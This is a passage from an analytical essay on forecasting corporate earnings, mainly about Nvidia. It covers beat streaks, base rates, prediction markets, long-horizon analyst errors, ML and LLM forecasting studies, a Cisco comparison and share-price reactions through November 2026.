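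24/7 Wall St., however, counts only six quarters in which Nvidia beat forecasts for both revenue and EPS. The likely reason is a $4.5 billion charge in the spring of 2025, when new export rules left the company with chips made for China that it could not sell there. Non-GAAP EPS was $0.81 with the charge and $0.96 without it, against a consensus of about $0.93. Using the $0.81 figure ends the EPS streak in May 2025 but doesn't affect the revenue streak.

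### The chance of a beat in February 2027

Nvidia forecast revenue of $130.0 billion, plus or minus 3%, for the quarter that ends in January 2027, or $126.1 billion to $133.9 billion. OpenCapital's *Nvidia NVDA Q3 2026 earnings* lists a late-November consensus of $130.80 billion and a report date of February 24. Anyone can score a prediction that Nvidia will report revenue above $130.80 billion.

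One way to estimate the chance starts from a prior, the probability one would assign before looking at Nvidia's own record, and expresses it as a number of imaginary past quarters. A prior of 80% worth ten quarters amounts to eight beats and two misses. Adding the 17 real beats gives

(8 + 17) / (10 + 17) = 25/27 = 93%

Giving the prior the weight of ten quarters is a judgment about how much Nvidia can differ from other large companies. With a weight of fifty quarters, the same streak would give an estimate of only 57/67, or 85%.

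The calculation treats the 17 quarters as independent, but they were not. The same boom in AI spending was behind nearly all of the results. The same managers issued the guidance, mostly with the same caution, and many of the same analysts underestimated the same customers' spending. Because these conditions persisted from one quarter to the next, a result above the forecast made another more likely. The streak is therefore weaker evidence than 17 independent results would be.

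At the extreme, if the quarters had moved entirely together, the streak would count as a single observation, and the estimate would be 9/11, or 82%. For intermediate cases there is a standard formula for the effective sample size, the number of independent quarters that would carry as much information. If n quarters have an average correlation of r with one another, it is

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If the correlation between quarterly results is 0.2, 17 quarters provide only about as much information as four independent ones. Nobody can measure the true correlation from an unbroken streak, because the results don't vary.

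The streak also begins, by definition, just after a quarter that didn't beat. Starting the count in May 2022 adds one beat and one miss. The index's revenue rate, rounded to 70%, is another possible prior. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Beats / quarters | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 80% prior, 17 independent beats | 25 / 27 | 93% |
| Count starts in May 2022 | 26 / 29 | 90% |
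| 70% prior | 24 / 27 | 89% |
| Correlation of 0.2 | 12 / 14 | 86% |

Making all three changes together lowers the estimate to 77%, which is probably too pessimistic. Correlation makes the streak weaker evidence of Nvidia's beat rate over the next ten years, but the next report comes three months after the last one, and the conditions that produced the streak may well still be present. So the chance of a beat in February depends largely on whether demand holds until the end of January.

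Nvidia warned of large shortfalls before two of its 32 quarterly reports from February 2019 to November 2026, so such collapses have preceded roughly 6% of reports. If the chance of another collapse this quarter is 6%, and the chance of a beat without one is 95%, the overall chance of a beat is 0.94 × 0.95, or 89%. The 95% is also a judgment, and allows for an ordinary narrow miss, which didn't happen during the streak but nearly did in February 2023.

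The guidance gives some reasons to expect a beat and others to doubt one. The quarter "includes an additional week", according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026), which reproduces the release. The forecast of $130.0 billion over 14 weeks is $9.3 billion a week, only 4% more than in the previous quarter, when total revenue grew by 20%. The forecast also assumes no revenue from data-center processors in China. Both suggest that the forecast is cautious and that the company will beat it. But a wider range may mean that managers are less sure than usual, and the company's new Vera Rubin systems have only just begun to ship. A new US rule also restricts Chinese companies' use of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centers, which could reduce orders there.

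On balance, a probability just under 90% is easier to defend than 93%. The difference is small for one call, but someone who gives 93% to every claim of this kind would expect seven in a hundred to fail, compared with twelve at 88%.

The estimated probability of a beat should be somewhat lower for EPS than for revenue. Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall from 74.9% to between 71% and 72%, and its non-GAAP operating expenses to reach $10.7 billion. At the midpoint of the guidance, with a 17% tax rate and the same number of shares, it would earn $2.82 a share before interest and investment income, compared with the consensus of $2.87. On those assumptions, Nvidia would need revenue of about $131.9 billion to match the EPS consensus, so revenue between $130.8 billion and $131.9 billion would beat the revenue forecast but miss the EPS forecast, unless other income made up the difference.

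The estimate should also change if the consensus does. To beat the consensus of $130.80 billion, Nvidia would need to exceed the midpoint of its guidance by more than 0.6%, which it has done in 17 of the 19 quarters since May 2022. If analysts raised the consensus to $134 billion by February, Nvidia would need to exceed the midpoint by more than 3.1%, which it has done in 14 of those quarters. The log entry for the call should therefore include the $130.80 billion figure.

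### Whisper numbers, crowds and prediction markets

Traders often expect more than the published consensus, and they call these informal expectations whisper numbers. Before Nvidia's November 2025 report, the company's revenue guidance was $54 billion and the consensus was $55.03 billion, while a survey by traders at JPMorgan indicated $56.32 billion, according to Stocktwits' *When Does Nvidia Report Q3 Earnings?*. Nvidia reported $57.0 billion, beating the survey figure by about $0.7 billion, the consensus by $2.0 billion and the guidance by $3.0 billion.

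The same survey's forecast for the following quarter was $63.02 billion, and Nvidia's revenue was $68.1 billion. The traders had underestimated the first result by 1.2% and the second by 7.5%. One survey is too little evidence to judge how well traders forecast, but it shows that even a well-informed forecast for a fast-growing company can quickly go out of date.

Mark Bagnoli, Messod Beneish and Susan Watts tested whispers more systematically in *Whisper Forecasts of Quarterly Earnings per Share* (1999). They collected whispers from the mid-1990s, many of them from websites and the press, and compared them with the consensus from the data provider First Call. The whispers reflected the market's expectations better than the consensus did, and trading on the difference between whisper and consensus earned unusually high returns. The study predates Regulation Fair Disclosure, so its result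 may not hold today.

Whispers are also hard to score because different websites and trading desks publish different ones. Even basic details need checking. Before Nvidia's autumn report, Earnings Whispers (2026), a website that publishes such numbers, gave November 25 as the expected date, eight days after the actual one.

Estimize, founded in 2011, collects earnings forecasts openly from fund managers, independent investors, students and others. *The Value of Crowdsourced Earnings Forecasts* (2016), by Russell Jame, Rick Johnston, Stanimir Markov and Michael Wolfe, examined 51,012 of these forecasts from more than 3,000 contributors. The crowd's average helped to predict earnings even when the analysts' consensus was already known, and it helped more when more people contributed. The paper concluded that such forecasts usefully supplement those of professional analysts.

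Averaging many people's forecasts helps less when they copy one another. Zhi Da and Xing Huang's *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* (2020) reports an experiment, run with Estimize, in which some contributors could see other people's forecasts and some could not. Seeing them made individual forecasts more accurate but the average less accurate, because people gave less weight to their private information. Estimize then began hiding other forecasts from contributors until they had submitted their own. Copying could also explain why a sell-side consensus of two or three dozen estimates can be wrong in the same direction for years. Analysts can see each other's estimates, and they all start from the company's guidance.

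In September 2025, the prediction market Polymarket began offering contracts on whether a company will beat a stated EPS figure for the quarter. That figure is the consensus on the day the contract opens. The rules specify whether GAAP or non-GAAP EPS applies, and the contract is settled using the company's own earnings release. A result equal to the threshold counts as "no", as does a report more than 45 days late.

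Fixing the threshold when a contract opens prevents disputes, but the price may then reflect the chance of beating an older forecast than the one in the news. If a contract on Nvidia's third quarter had opened on June 30, 2026 with that day's consensus, its threshold would have been $2.35. By September analysts expected $2.47, so a result of $2.40 would have paid out as a beat even though journalists would have reported it as a miss.

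Kalshi is an exchange supervised by the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission. Its early contracts around earnings were mostly about words that executives might say on the conference call, or operating figures such as the number of cars delivered. The contracts on words are settled using a recording or transcript of the call. Whether an executive will say "China" has little to do with profit, so the price of that contract is no evidence about whether the company will beat the forecast.

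There is more evidence on the calibration of prediction markets in general than on that of earnings contracts. *Makers and Takers* (2025), by Constantin Bürgi, Wanying Deng and Karl Whelan, analyzed more than 300,000 Kalshi contracts on all subjects. Prices were informative and became more accurate as the deadline approached, but cheap contracts paid out less often than their prices implied and expensive ones slightly more often. If earnings contracts follow the same pattern, a 95-cent price on Nvidia beating the forecast would, if anything, slightly understate the chance.

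Testing that would take many contracts. Of 100 independent contracts priced at 90 cents, about 90 should pay out, but chance alone would often produce anything from 84 to 96. Contracts from the same earnings season aren't independent, since the share of companies that beat forecasts rose from 74% to 87% within two quarters. If every company's contract were priced at 80 cents, the prices would look well calibrated in an average season but wouldn't show which companies were more likely to beat.

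A forecaster can compare the estimate of just under 90% for February's report with the price of a liquid contract. A price of 97 cents would be a reason to look for something the traders might know, such as a customer's spending plans published since November, though it wouldn't show that the estimate was wrong. It would also be a reason to check the contract's threshold, because the company could report EPS above $2.87 without revenue above $130.80 billion, or the reverse.

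## Estimating how far forecasts for one to five years ahead will miss

Companies usually beat the forecast in place just before a quarterly report, but forecasts made a year ahead are too high more often than too low. FactSet compares the total EPS that analysts forecast on December 31 for all S&P 500 companies over the following year with the actual total. From 2000 to 2024, the forecast exceeded the result by 6.2% on average, according to Butters, and it was too high in 17 of the 25 years.

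### One year ahead

Most of that average comes from four years. Forecasts were too high by 36% in 2001, 43% in 2008, 29% in 2009 and 27% in 2020. Those errors add up to 135 of the about 155 percentage points for the whole period. The average error in the other 21 years was 0.9%.

Statisticians call such a distribution skewed because nearly all the largest errors lie on one side. A recession can cut companies' profits by a third within months, while profits rarely rise that far above a forecast. The average of a skewed distribution can be far from a typical case, so a forecaster who cuts every estimate by 6.2% will usually cut too much, yet the estimates will still be much too high in a crisis.

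Leaving out the four bad years gives a better idea of an ordinary year, but nobody knows in December whether the next year will be ordinary. Because those four years make up 16% of the record, a more useful forecast would give an 84% chance of a small error and a 16% chance of an error averaging 34%. The overall average is still 6.2%, but the reader can also see how bad a bad year might be.

For 2026, the simple correction of cutting the forecast by the average error moved it further from analysts' later estimates. In early December 2025 analysts expected index EPS of $309.22 for the coming year, and Butters showed that the average error would reduce it to $290.11. By December 31 the estimate was $311.30, so the same cut would have given about $292. Butters reported that analysts then raised the estimate to $340.49 by June 30, 2026, and to $361.38 by August 31. It was $367.07 on December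 3, according to MarketWatch's *Analysts see record S&P 500 earnings next year* (2026).

That figure still includes estimates for the fourth quarter. It is 18% above the original forecast and 26% above the corrected one, which means the correction has so far made the forecast less accurate.

Investment gains at Alphabet and Amazon explain part of the rise. Yardeni QuickTakes' *Raising Our S&P 500 Earnings & Price Targets Outlook Due To FEMO* (2026) calculates that these gains and a tax gain at Meta added $5.88 to index EPS in the first quarter and $14.00 in the second. The $19.88 total is about 40% of the increase up to the end of August and 36% of the increase up to December 3. Both percentages are approximate because Yardeni and FactSet use different data.

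Without the $19.88, the 2026 figure would be about $347, almost 12% above the forecast made a year earlier, so analysts had underestimated ordinary profits too. Spending on AI was a large part of the reason. Ben Snider, chief US equity strategist at Goldman Sachs, estimated that it would drive about 40% of the index's EPS growth in 2026.

Strategists did no better than analysts of individual companies. In January Goldman Sachs (2026) expected EPS to grow 12% during the year, which implies about $307. By late May Goldman Sachs (2026) expected 24% growth, to $340, which was also too low. Yardeni's firm had forecast $330 since early May and raised its forecast to $375 in August.

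The rule was wrong about the direction of the error in eight of the previous 25 years, so one more exception doesn't refute it. The size of the error is more unusual, but it has a precedent. In 2021, when the economy recovered from the pandemic faster than analysts expected, their forecast was too low by close to a fifth.

Analysts expect EPS of $427.70 for 2027. FactSet's updated 25-year record shows an average overestimate of 5.9%, with forecasts too high in 16 years. Cutting the 2027 estimate by that average gives about $402, but EPS is unlikely to land there. It will be closer to $424 if 2027 resembles the ordinary years in the record, or $320 if it resembles the four bad ones.

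The 2027 estimate also implies more growth than its 17% increase over the 2026 figure suggests. According to the Yardeni note, the estimate includes no future investment gains. It is 23% above the 2026 figure without such gains, $347.

### Five years ahead

Errors compound over longer periods. Many analysts publish a long-term growth forecast, the average yearly rate at which they expect a company's EPS to grow over the next three to five years. Much of the argument for buying an expensive technology share depends on such forecasts, since most of the profits that would justify its price are years away.

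Louis Chan, Jason Karceski and Josef Lakonishok compared these forecasts with results in *The Level and Persistence of Growth Rates* (2003). In the 1980s and 1990s, the typical forecast was for growth of about 14.5% a year, while the typical company's profit grew about 9% a year over the next five years. Earnings of $1.00 a share would grow to $1.97 after five years at 14.5%, but to $1.54 at 9%, so an error of 5.5 percentage points a year makes the fifth-year forecast 28% too high.

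The gap was wider among the companies with the highest forecasts. Analysts expected the top fifth to grow by more than 20% a year, but the typical company in that group grew about half that fast. If a company grows 11% a year instead of 22%, the forecast for its fifth year is 60% too high. Even these comparisons make the forecasts look more accurate than they were, because researchers can measure five-year growth only for companies that survive that long.

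The same paper tests whether fast growth lasts, using US company accounts going back to 1951. It counts the companies whose growth beat each year's median for several years in a row. If growth were a coin toss, 1 company in 32, or 3.1%, would beat the median five years running. The actual share for profits was close to that. Sales growth lasted somewhat longer than chance would predict, which is a reason to forecast sales before profits.

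These averages cover thousands of companies, so analysts may still be able to identify a few whose growth will last. But if they often could, the highest forecasts should have done better. More recent data show little improvement. Marc Goedhart, Rishi Raj and Abhishek Saxena of the consulting firm McKinsey found in *Equity analysts: Still too bullish* (2010) that, over 25 years, analysts had typically expected profits to grow by 10% to 12% a year, but profits actually grew by about 6%.

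Rafael La Porta's *Expectations and the Cross-Section of Stock Returns* (1996) used share prices to test whether investors believed analysts' long-term growth forecasts. La Porta sorted US stocks into ten groups each year by these forecasts and followed their returns, mostly during the 1980s. Over the next year, the stocks with the lowest forecasts beat those with the highest by about 20 percentage points. This is consistent with investors overpaying for high-forecast stocks and underpaying for low-forecast ones. The higher returns could also be a reward for risk, but the low-forecast stocks did not appear to be riskier.

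*Diagnostic Expectations and Stock Returns* (2019), by Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli, La Porta and Andrei Shleifer, extended the test to 2015 and found a similar pattern. The tenth of stocks with the highest forecasts returned about 3% in the following year, and the lowest tenth returned about 15%. It also found that companies in the top group had usually grown quickly before analysts became hopeful. Their growth then slowed, and analysts cut their forecasts over the next few years.

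The four economists think that analysts exaggerate a real pattern. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 10% of fast-growing companies become giants, compared with 2% of other companies. Fast growth then makes success five times as likely, but an analyst who has the famous successes in mind may act as if 25% of fast-growing companies will become giants. The forecasts for the group will then be too high on average.

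This explanation allows for exceptions such as Nvidia. High growth forecasts are usually too high, but for a few companies they are far too low. The average miss for the group is stronger evidence about a company that an analyst has just begun to praise than about one that has already outgrown its forecasts for several years, though the latter's size is an obstacle to further growth.

*The Base Rate Book* (Credit Suisse, 2016), by Michael Mauboussin, Dan Callahan and Darius Majd, groups about 1,000 of the world's largest companies in each year since 1950 by their sales. For each group, it shows how fast sales grew over the next one, three, five and ten years, after inflation. Larger companies grew more slowly on average, and their growth rates differed less from one another. Very fast growth was rarer over longer periods.

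An analyst can look up a forecast in such a table and see how many companies of that size have achieved it. If none has in 65 years, the forecast may still come true, but the analyst should be able to explain what is different this time.

Base rates need not replace what is known about the company. A standard way to combine the two starts from the average for the class and moves part of the way toward the company's own recent growth:

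expected growth = class average + r × (company's recent growth − class average)

Here r is the correlation between growth in one period and the next, assuming that growth rates vary about equally in both. If r is 0, the company's recent growth doesn't help predict its future growth, and if r is 1, its recent growth rate will continue. If a company grew 50% last year, its class averages 8%, and r is 0.3, the estimate for next year is 8 + 0.3 × (50 − 8), or about 21%. r is usually smaller for longer periods, so a five-year forecast should be closer to the class average than a one-year forecast.

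### Forecasts by machines

A computer model doesn't have analysts' incentive to please investment banks, so comparing its forecasts with theirs may show how much of their error was avoidable. Jules van Binsbergen, Xiao Han and Alejandro Lopez-Lira made this comparison in *Man versus Machine Learning* (2023). They trained a random forest, a method that averages the predictions of many decision trees, on company accounts, economic data and analysts' own forecasts. They retrained it over time and used it to predict EPS up to two years ahead for US companies from 1986 to 2019.

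One quarter ahead, analysts' forecasts were too high by about three cents a share on average. Two years ahead, analysts expected about $1.77 a share, and companies earned about $1.39. The random forest's average forecast was almost exactly right at both horizons. The paper also reported that shares did worse when analysts were more optimistic than the random forest, which suggests that investors had shared the analysts' optimism.

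Yingguang Zhang, Yandi Zhu and Juhani Linnainmaa argue in *Man versus Machine Learning Revisited* (2025) that some of the model's success came from using information from after the date of its forecasts, a flaw known as look-ahead bias. Once they removed it, the trading profits disappeared, and simple linear models forecast as accurately as the random forest. The analysts' error of 38 cents does not depend on the model, since it is their forecast minus the actual result. It is uncertain how much of that error anyone could have corrected at the time.

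The same problem is harder to avoid with language models, because their training data may include the results they are supposed to predict. In *Financial Statement Analysis with Large Language Models* (2024), Alex Kim, Maximilian Muhn and Valeri Nikolaev gave GPT-4 balance sheets and income statements with the companies' names removed and the dates replaced by labels such as "year t". They asked it whether each company's profits would rise or fall the next year. When they told the model to work through trends and financial ratios first, it was right about 60% of the time, compared with about 53% for analysts. A specialized neural network trained on the same kind of data also reached about 60%.

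In tests, GPT-4 could rarely identify the companies from the numbers, and its accuracy was similar for a year after its training data ended, so memory is unlikely to explain most of the result. But readers can infer little about the size of profits from a 60% success rate on their direction. They also can't use that rate directly to judge whether a company will beat the consensus, which already reflects the expected direction.

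Memory is a more serious problem when the model can identify the company it is forecasting. In *The Memorization Problem* (2025), Lopez-Lira, Yuehua Tang and Mingyin Zhu found that GPT-4o could recall many past stock-index levels and economic figures exactly. Telling it to ignore everything after a certain date did not reliably prevent this, and it could often work out which company a disguised text described. A claim that a model "would have predicted" Nvidia's growth in 2023 is therefore very weak evidence that it can forecast. Models, like people, can be tested fairly only on forecasts recorded in advance.

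### Two technology booms

In the late 1990s Cisco Systems was in a position much like Nvidia's today. It sold the routers and switches that direct internet traffic, and its customers were building networks quickly. It beat the earnings consensus quarter after quarter, often by exactly one cent. Its sales rose 56% to $18.9 billion in the fiscal year that ended in July 2000. Later in 2000 it expected growth of at least 50% in the next fiscal year, which would have brought sales to more than $28 billion.

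Cisco's sales came to $22.3 billion, about a fifth less than forecast. The annual total doesn't show how suddenly sales dropped. In the quarter that ended in April 2001, they fell 30% from the quarter before, and Cisco wrote off more than $2 billion of equipment and parts that it no longer expected to sell. Its sales fell 15% in the following fiscal year. In January 2001, Nortel, a Canadian maker of telecommunications equipment, was still forecasting growth of about 30% for the year. It halved the forecast in February, and its sales for the year fell by more than a third.

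Part of the error came from a false belief, often repeated by executives and officials, that internet traffic was doubling every hundred days, which would multiply it by about twelve in a year. Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko estimated in *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet* (1998) that it was doubling about once a year. That was still very fast, and people who believed in the internet's future were right about it, but they overestimated how much equipment it would need by 2001.

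Shortages also led Cisco to overestimate future sales. When parts were scarce, some customers ordered more than they needed, or placed the same order with several suppliers, to be sure of getting something. Cisco treated those orders as real demand and committed to buying more parts. Once supplies improved, customers canceled the extra orders.

Since 2023, forecasts have instead been too low. Early that year, analysts expected Nvidia's fiscal 2024 revenue to be about $30 billion, but it was $60.9 billion. Revenue exceeded early forecasts by about 40% in fiscal 2025 and about 10% in fiscal 2026. In January 2026, analysts expected roughly $320 billion for fiscal 2027. If Nvidia only meets its guidance for the last quarter, revenue will be about a third higher than that.

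The starting year matters here too, because a record that begins one year earlier, with fiscal 2023, contains a large overestimate as well as four underestimates. Analysts had expected Nvidia's revenue that year to be about $35 billion, but it was $27.0 billion in a year when sales of gaming chips collapsed.

Analysts have also underestimated how much the large cloud companies would spend. According to a Goldman Sachs analysis from December 2025, the consensus at the start of both 2024 and 2025 implied that these companies' capital spending would grow by about 20% that year, but it grew by more than 50% in both years. Goldman Sachs later reported that in one quarter of 2026, the consensus for that year's spending rose by another $130 billion, to $670 billion.

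Forecasts of capital spending can miss even though companies set that spending themselves, because analysts rely heavily on announced plans and the companies have kept raising them. In August 2026, Amazon's capital spending outlook for the year was about $220 billion, against a consensus of $206.1 billion (Sapariya, Ambhore and Savla, 2026, *Amazon postQ*). Its second-quarter spending was 9.1% above consensus. Analysts then raised their estimates for the year by 7.7%, which brought them roughly into line with the new plan but made little allowance for another increase.

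Forecasters have also been surprised by the revenue of AI laboratories, the companies that develop the leading models. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and careers, scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion of annualized revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, they reached $100 billion by July. Across all the forecasts he scored, AI experts came closer than superforecasters but also expected too little, while AI company leaders expected slightly too much.

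Annualized revenue is usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so a fast-growing company may have annualized revenue of $100 billion in July and still take in much less than that during the calendar year. Annualized revenue also rises and falls faster than annual revenue. Anyone scoring the $90 billion forecast strictly would wait for the December figure, although revenue would have to fall sharply to change the result.

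At least one of the laboratories' own forecasts has been fairly accurate. Documents that *The New York Times* obtained in September 2024 showed that OpenAI expected revenue of $11.6 billion in 2025, and its actual revenue was about $13 billion. As with Nvidia's guidance, the company knew more than outsiders did, but its forecast was still too low.

These three sets of forecasts are less independent than they look. AI laboratories rent computing power from cloud companies, which buy chips from Nvidia, so stronger-than-expected demand for chatbots and AI agents can make all three sets too low at once, and weaker-than-expected demand would make them all too high. Someone who cites Nvidia, capital spending and laboratory revenue as three separate successes for the optimists is counting much of the same evidence three times.

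Cisco outgrew its forecasts through most of the 1990s, so anyone judging by that record in the summer of 2000 would have concluded that analysts were too cautious. The large errors came when the boom ended and forecasts proved too high, which the earlier record gave no reason to expect.

Many of Cisco's customers during its boom were young telecommunications companies with heavy debts and little revenue. Nvidia's biggest customers are among the most profitable companies in the world, and AI already brings in a lot of revenue. But Cisco lent money to its customers, and Nvidia also finances some of the data centers that buy its chips (Vance, 2026, *Nvidia projects $673 billion in sales as AI demand widens*), which makes those sales weaker evidence of demand.

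Choosing Cisco as the comparison also prejudges the answer, because people remember Cisco for the collapse of its boom. Amazon was another leading technology company in 2000, and its sales kept growing for the next quarter of a century, so someone who compared Nvidia with Amazon would reach a very different view. A reference class of one company is an analogy, and a forecaster can usually find an analogy for either conclusion.

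### A range for Nvidia's fiscal 2028

Nvidia gave its first forecast for a full year ahead on August 26, 2026, when its finance chief, Colette Kress, said revenue would grow about 70% in fiscal 2028. Analysts had expected 44% on average, according to LSEG. *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast* (Gerut, 2026) put the difference at about $100 billion of revenue. Nvidia raised the outlook to 75% in November, and Kress repeated that figure on December 1, according to *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang’s Return* (EconoTimes, 2026).

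The forecast rose by more than the change in the growth percentage suggests, because expected revenue for fiscal 2027, the base for that growth, rose too. In August, 70% growth on the revenue analysts then expected for fiscal 2027 implied revenue of $673 billion the following year. By November, the fiscal 2027 estimate had risen to about $424 billion and the following year's forecast to $741 billion, a 10% increase in three months for a year that had not begun.

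One way to judge how unusual $741 billion would be is to look at how fast technology companies grew when they were already very large. Between 2015 and 2025, Amazon, Apple, Alphabet and Microsoft began a total of 23 fiscal years after a year with sales above $200 billion. Their annual reports show median sales growth of 11% in those years. Without the two highest and two lowest cases, growth ranged from −2% to 22%. The highest figure was 38%, at Amazon in 2020, when the pandemic pushed shoppers online.

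Nvidia's history is another reference class. In the eight fiscal years from 2020 to 2027, its revenue growth was −7%, 53%, 61%, 0%, 126%, 114%, 65% and, if it meets its guidance for the final quarter, 96%. The median is 63%. Without the highest and lowest years, the range is 0% to 114%. A class that starts in fiscal 2024, when the AI boom reached Nvidia's sales, leaves out both years without growth.

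| Reference class | Range of growth | Median | Fiscal 2028 revenue at the median | Revenue range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large technology companies | −2% to 22% | 11% | $470 billion | $415–516 billion |
| Nvidia, fiscal 2020–2027 | 0% to 114% | 63% | $692 billion | $424–907 billion |
| Nvidia, fiscal 2024–2027 | 65% to 126% | 105% | $869 billion | $701–957 billion |

Nvidia's 75% is far above anything in the first class, somewhat above the middle of the second, and near the bottom of the version that starts in fiscal 2024. Someone could therefore use real data to call the same forecast absurd, reasonable or cautious, depending on which comparison they chose.

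Both classes have faults. None of the 23 cases among the very large companies followed a year in which sales had nearly doubled. Nvidia's history provides only eight years of data, and seven of them began with sales below $150 billion. Growing 75% from $424 billion would add $318 billion of revenue in one year, more than Nvidia's sales in fiscal 2024 and 2025 combined, both years of rapid growth.

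The formula for combining a class average with a company's own growth reduces the disagreement to one number, the correlation. Using the median of 11% for very large companies as the average, and Nvidia's latest growth of 96%, a correlation of 0.3 gives an estimate of 37%, or about $578 billion. A correlation of 0.6 gives 62%, or $686 billion. Reaching 75% requires a correlation of about 0.75, so anyone who accepts Nvidia's outlook is in effect claiming that most of the company's unusual growth last year will carry over into the next.

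Recent sales are a further check. Fiscal 2028 has 52 weeks, one fewer than fiscal 2027. If weekly sales stayed at the $9.3 billion that the latest guidance implies, revenue for the year would be about $483 billion, 14% more than the year before. Nvidia's sales would therefore have to fall from their current level for its growth to match the median for very large companies. The table shows the revenue that steady growth from that level would produce.

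| Growth in each quarter of fiscal 2028 | Revenue for the year | Growth over fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| −10% | $374 billion | −12% |
| 0% | $483 billion | 14% |
| 5% | $546 billion | 29% |
| 10% | $616 billion | 45% |
| 18% | about $741 billion | 75% |

Nvidia's revenue grew 18% in the second quarter of fiscal 2027 and 20% in the third. To meet its outlook, Nvidia would have to keep growing at roughly that pace for four more quarters, starting from a higher level, which is demanding.

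The company also has information that no table of past growth rates contains. According to Hsiao (2026), in *Nvidia caps its own growth at 70%*, Nvidia based its 70% outlook on the supply it could secure, not on a forecast of demand. Vance reported that Huang said shortages of memory and other components had prevented a higher figure. In November Nvidia attributed the increase to rising demand and greater support from its suppliers. If customers want more chips than Nvidia can deliver, a modest fall in demand would shorten the queue without reducing sales.

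Supply limits make the top of the Nvidia-only range hard to believe, because revenue of $900 billion would require much higher prices or far more chips and memory than Nvidia says it can obtain. Shortages are weaker evidence against a low outcome than they seem, because Cisco's customers were also waiting for deliveries in 2000, before its sales fell. The risk of a low outcome depends heavily on how many of Nvidia's orders customers would still want if they could get chips immediately from another supplier, and that number is unknown.

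An 80% range of about $480 billion to $800 billion for Nvidia's annual revenue seems defensible, with a middle estimate of about $660 billion. The bottom corresponds to a year in which weekly sales stop growing, and the top allows for Nvidia to exceed its outlook by 8%. A one-in-ten chance of revenue below $480 billion is, if anything, too low, since Nvidia's revenue failed to grow in two of the last eight fiscal years. A forecaster who expects more trouble could reasonably lower the bottom to $420 billion.

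On these numbers, growth of at least 75% is somewhat less likely than not. Nvidia has achieved it in three of the eight years, counting the current one, and the very large companies never have. A commentator who puts the chance at 90% has to rely on the company's knowledge of its orders and supplies. That may be good evidence, but this is Nvidia's first forecast of its kind, so nobody yet knows how accurate such forecasts are.

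## Judging forecasts of share prices

A forecaster could predict Nvidia's fiscal 2028 revenue exactly and still be wrong about its share price. Nvidia has beaten the revenue consensus in all 15 of its reports since May 2023, but its shares rose on the next trading day after seven of them and fell after eight.

### Nvidia's shares after its results

| Report | Share price, next trading day |
|---|---|
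| May 2023 | +24.4% |
| Aug 2023 | +0.1% |
| Nov 2023 | −2.5% |
| Feb 2024 | +16.4% |
| May 2024 | +9.3% |
| Aug 2024 | −6.4% |
| Nov 2024 | +0.5% |
| Feb 2025 | −8.5% |
| May 2025 | +3.3% |
| Aug 2025 | −0.8% |
| Nov 2025 | −3.2% |
| Feb 2026 | −5.5% |
| May 2026 | −1.3% to −1.8% |
| Aug 2026 | +8.7% |
| Nov 2026 | fell (about 6% over two days) |

*Nvidia Has Fallen After Four Straight Earnings Beats* (Tiarsmith, 2026) gives the changes from May 2025 to May 2026, and *U.S. stocks climb after strong Nvidia earnings* (Xinhua, 2026) gives the change for August 2026. The earlier changes compare closing prices before and after each report.

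The size of an earnings beat is a poor guide to how the share price will react. In August 2023 Nvidia's revenue was 20% above the consensus, but the shares barely moved because they had already more than tripled that year. In August 2026 the beat was much smaller, but Nvidia gave its first outlook for a full year ahead, which was far above analysts' expectations. Tiarsmith argues that whether the shares rise or fall depends on how guidance compares with what large investors expect. That fits August 2026 but not the following November, when the guidance was also above the consensus and the shares fell.

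A simple calculation shows how little a well-known forecast is worth to a buyer. Suppose everyone agrees that Nvidia has a 90% chance of beating the consensus, and that a beat would raise the shares by 1%. If the current price is fair, the likely small gain has to balance the unlikely loss:

0.90 × 1% = 0.10 × loss, so the loss after a miss is 9%

Someone who buys before every such report will be right nine times in ten but make nothing on average. To profit, a forecaster has to know something other investors don't. If the true chance of a beat were 95%, the average gain would be 0.95 × 1% − 0.05 × 9%, or 0.5% per report before trading costs.

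Large US companies show a similar imbalance. In FactSet's five-year averages, share prices rise about 1% around an earnings beat and fall between 2% and 3% around a miss. Because 78% of companies beat estimates, the gains and losses nearly cancel out.

Prices have not always adjusted this neatly. Victor Bernard and Jacob Thomas showed in *Post-Earnings-Announcement Drift* (1989) that shares kept moving in the direction of a surprise for weeks after the report. Over the next 60 trading days, the tenth of companies with the best surprises returned about 4 percentage points more than the tenth with the worst. Later research found much less of this drift among large companies, which many more investors watch. The drift would also help only someone who bought after the results, so it doesn't support buying shares in anticipation of a beat.

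### The week of November 17, 2026

Nvidia's November 2026 report came during a leadership crisis, so anyone scoring a forecast of the market's reaction has to decide which news moved the shares.

| Trading day | Closing price | Change | Main news about Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tue, Nov 17 | about $155.50 | – | Report of an SEC investigation; results after the close; board rules out Huang's return |
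| Wed, Nov 18 | – | fell | Early rally fades |
| Thu, Nov 19 | about $146 | about −6% over two days | – |
| Fri, Nov 20 | $125.53 | −14.0% | Report that the SEC is examining accounting |
| Mon, Nov 23 | $164.50 | +31.0% | Board reinstates Huang |

Tuesday's price of $155.46 is an estimate based on the 3.11% rise that The Bull reported for early Wednesday. The Bull gave $156.14 as the close before the results, but that appears to be Monday's close. Thursday's price is calculated from Friday's close and percentage fall, which Ma (2026) reported in *Nvidia plunges 14% amid SEC probe*.

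The first minutes of trading after the release give the clearest evidence of how investors judged the results themselves. Phillips (2026) reports in *Nvidia's First Report Without Jensen Huang* that the shares were up 2.3% at 4:26 p.m. on Tuesday, about half an hour before managers began their call with investors. Traders had seen the revenue, profit and guidance by then, but had not heard the chairman, Harvey Jones, say on the call that the board did not intend to bring Huang back. After-hours trading is thin, so 2.3% is a rough measure, but it suggests that investors liked the results.

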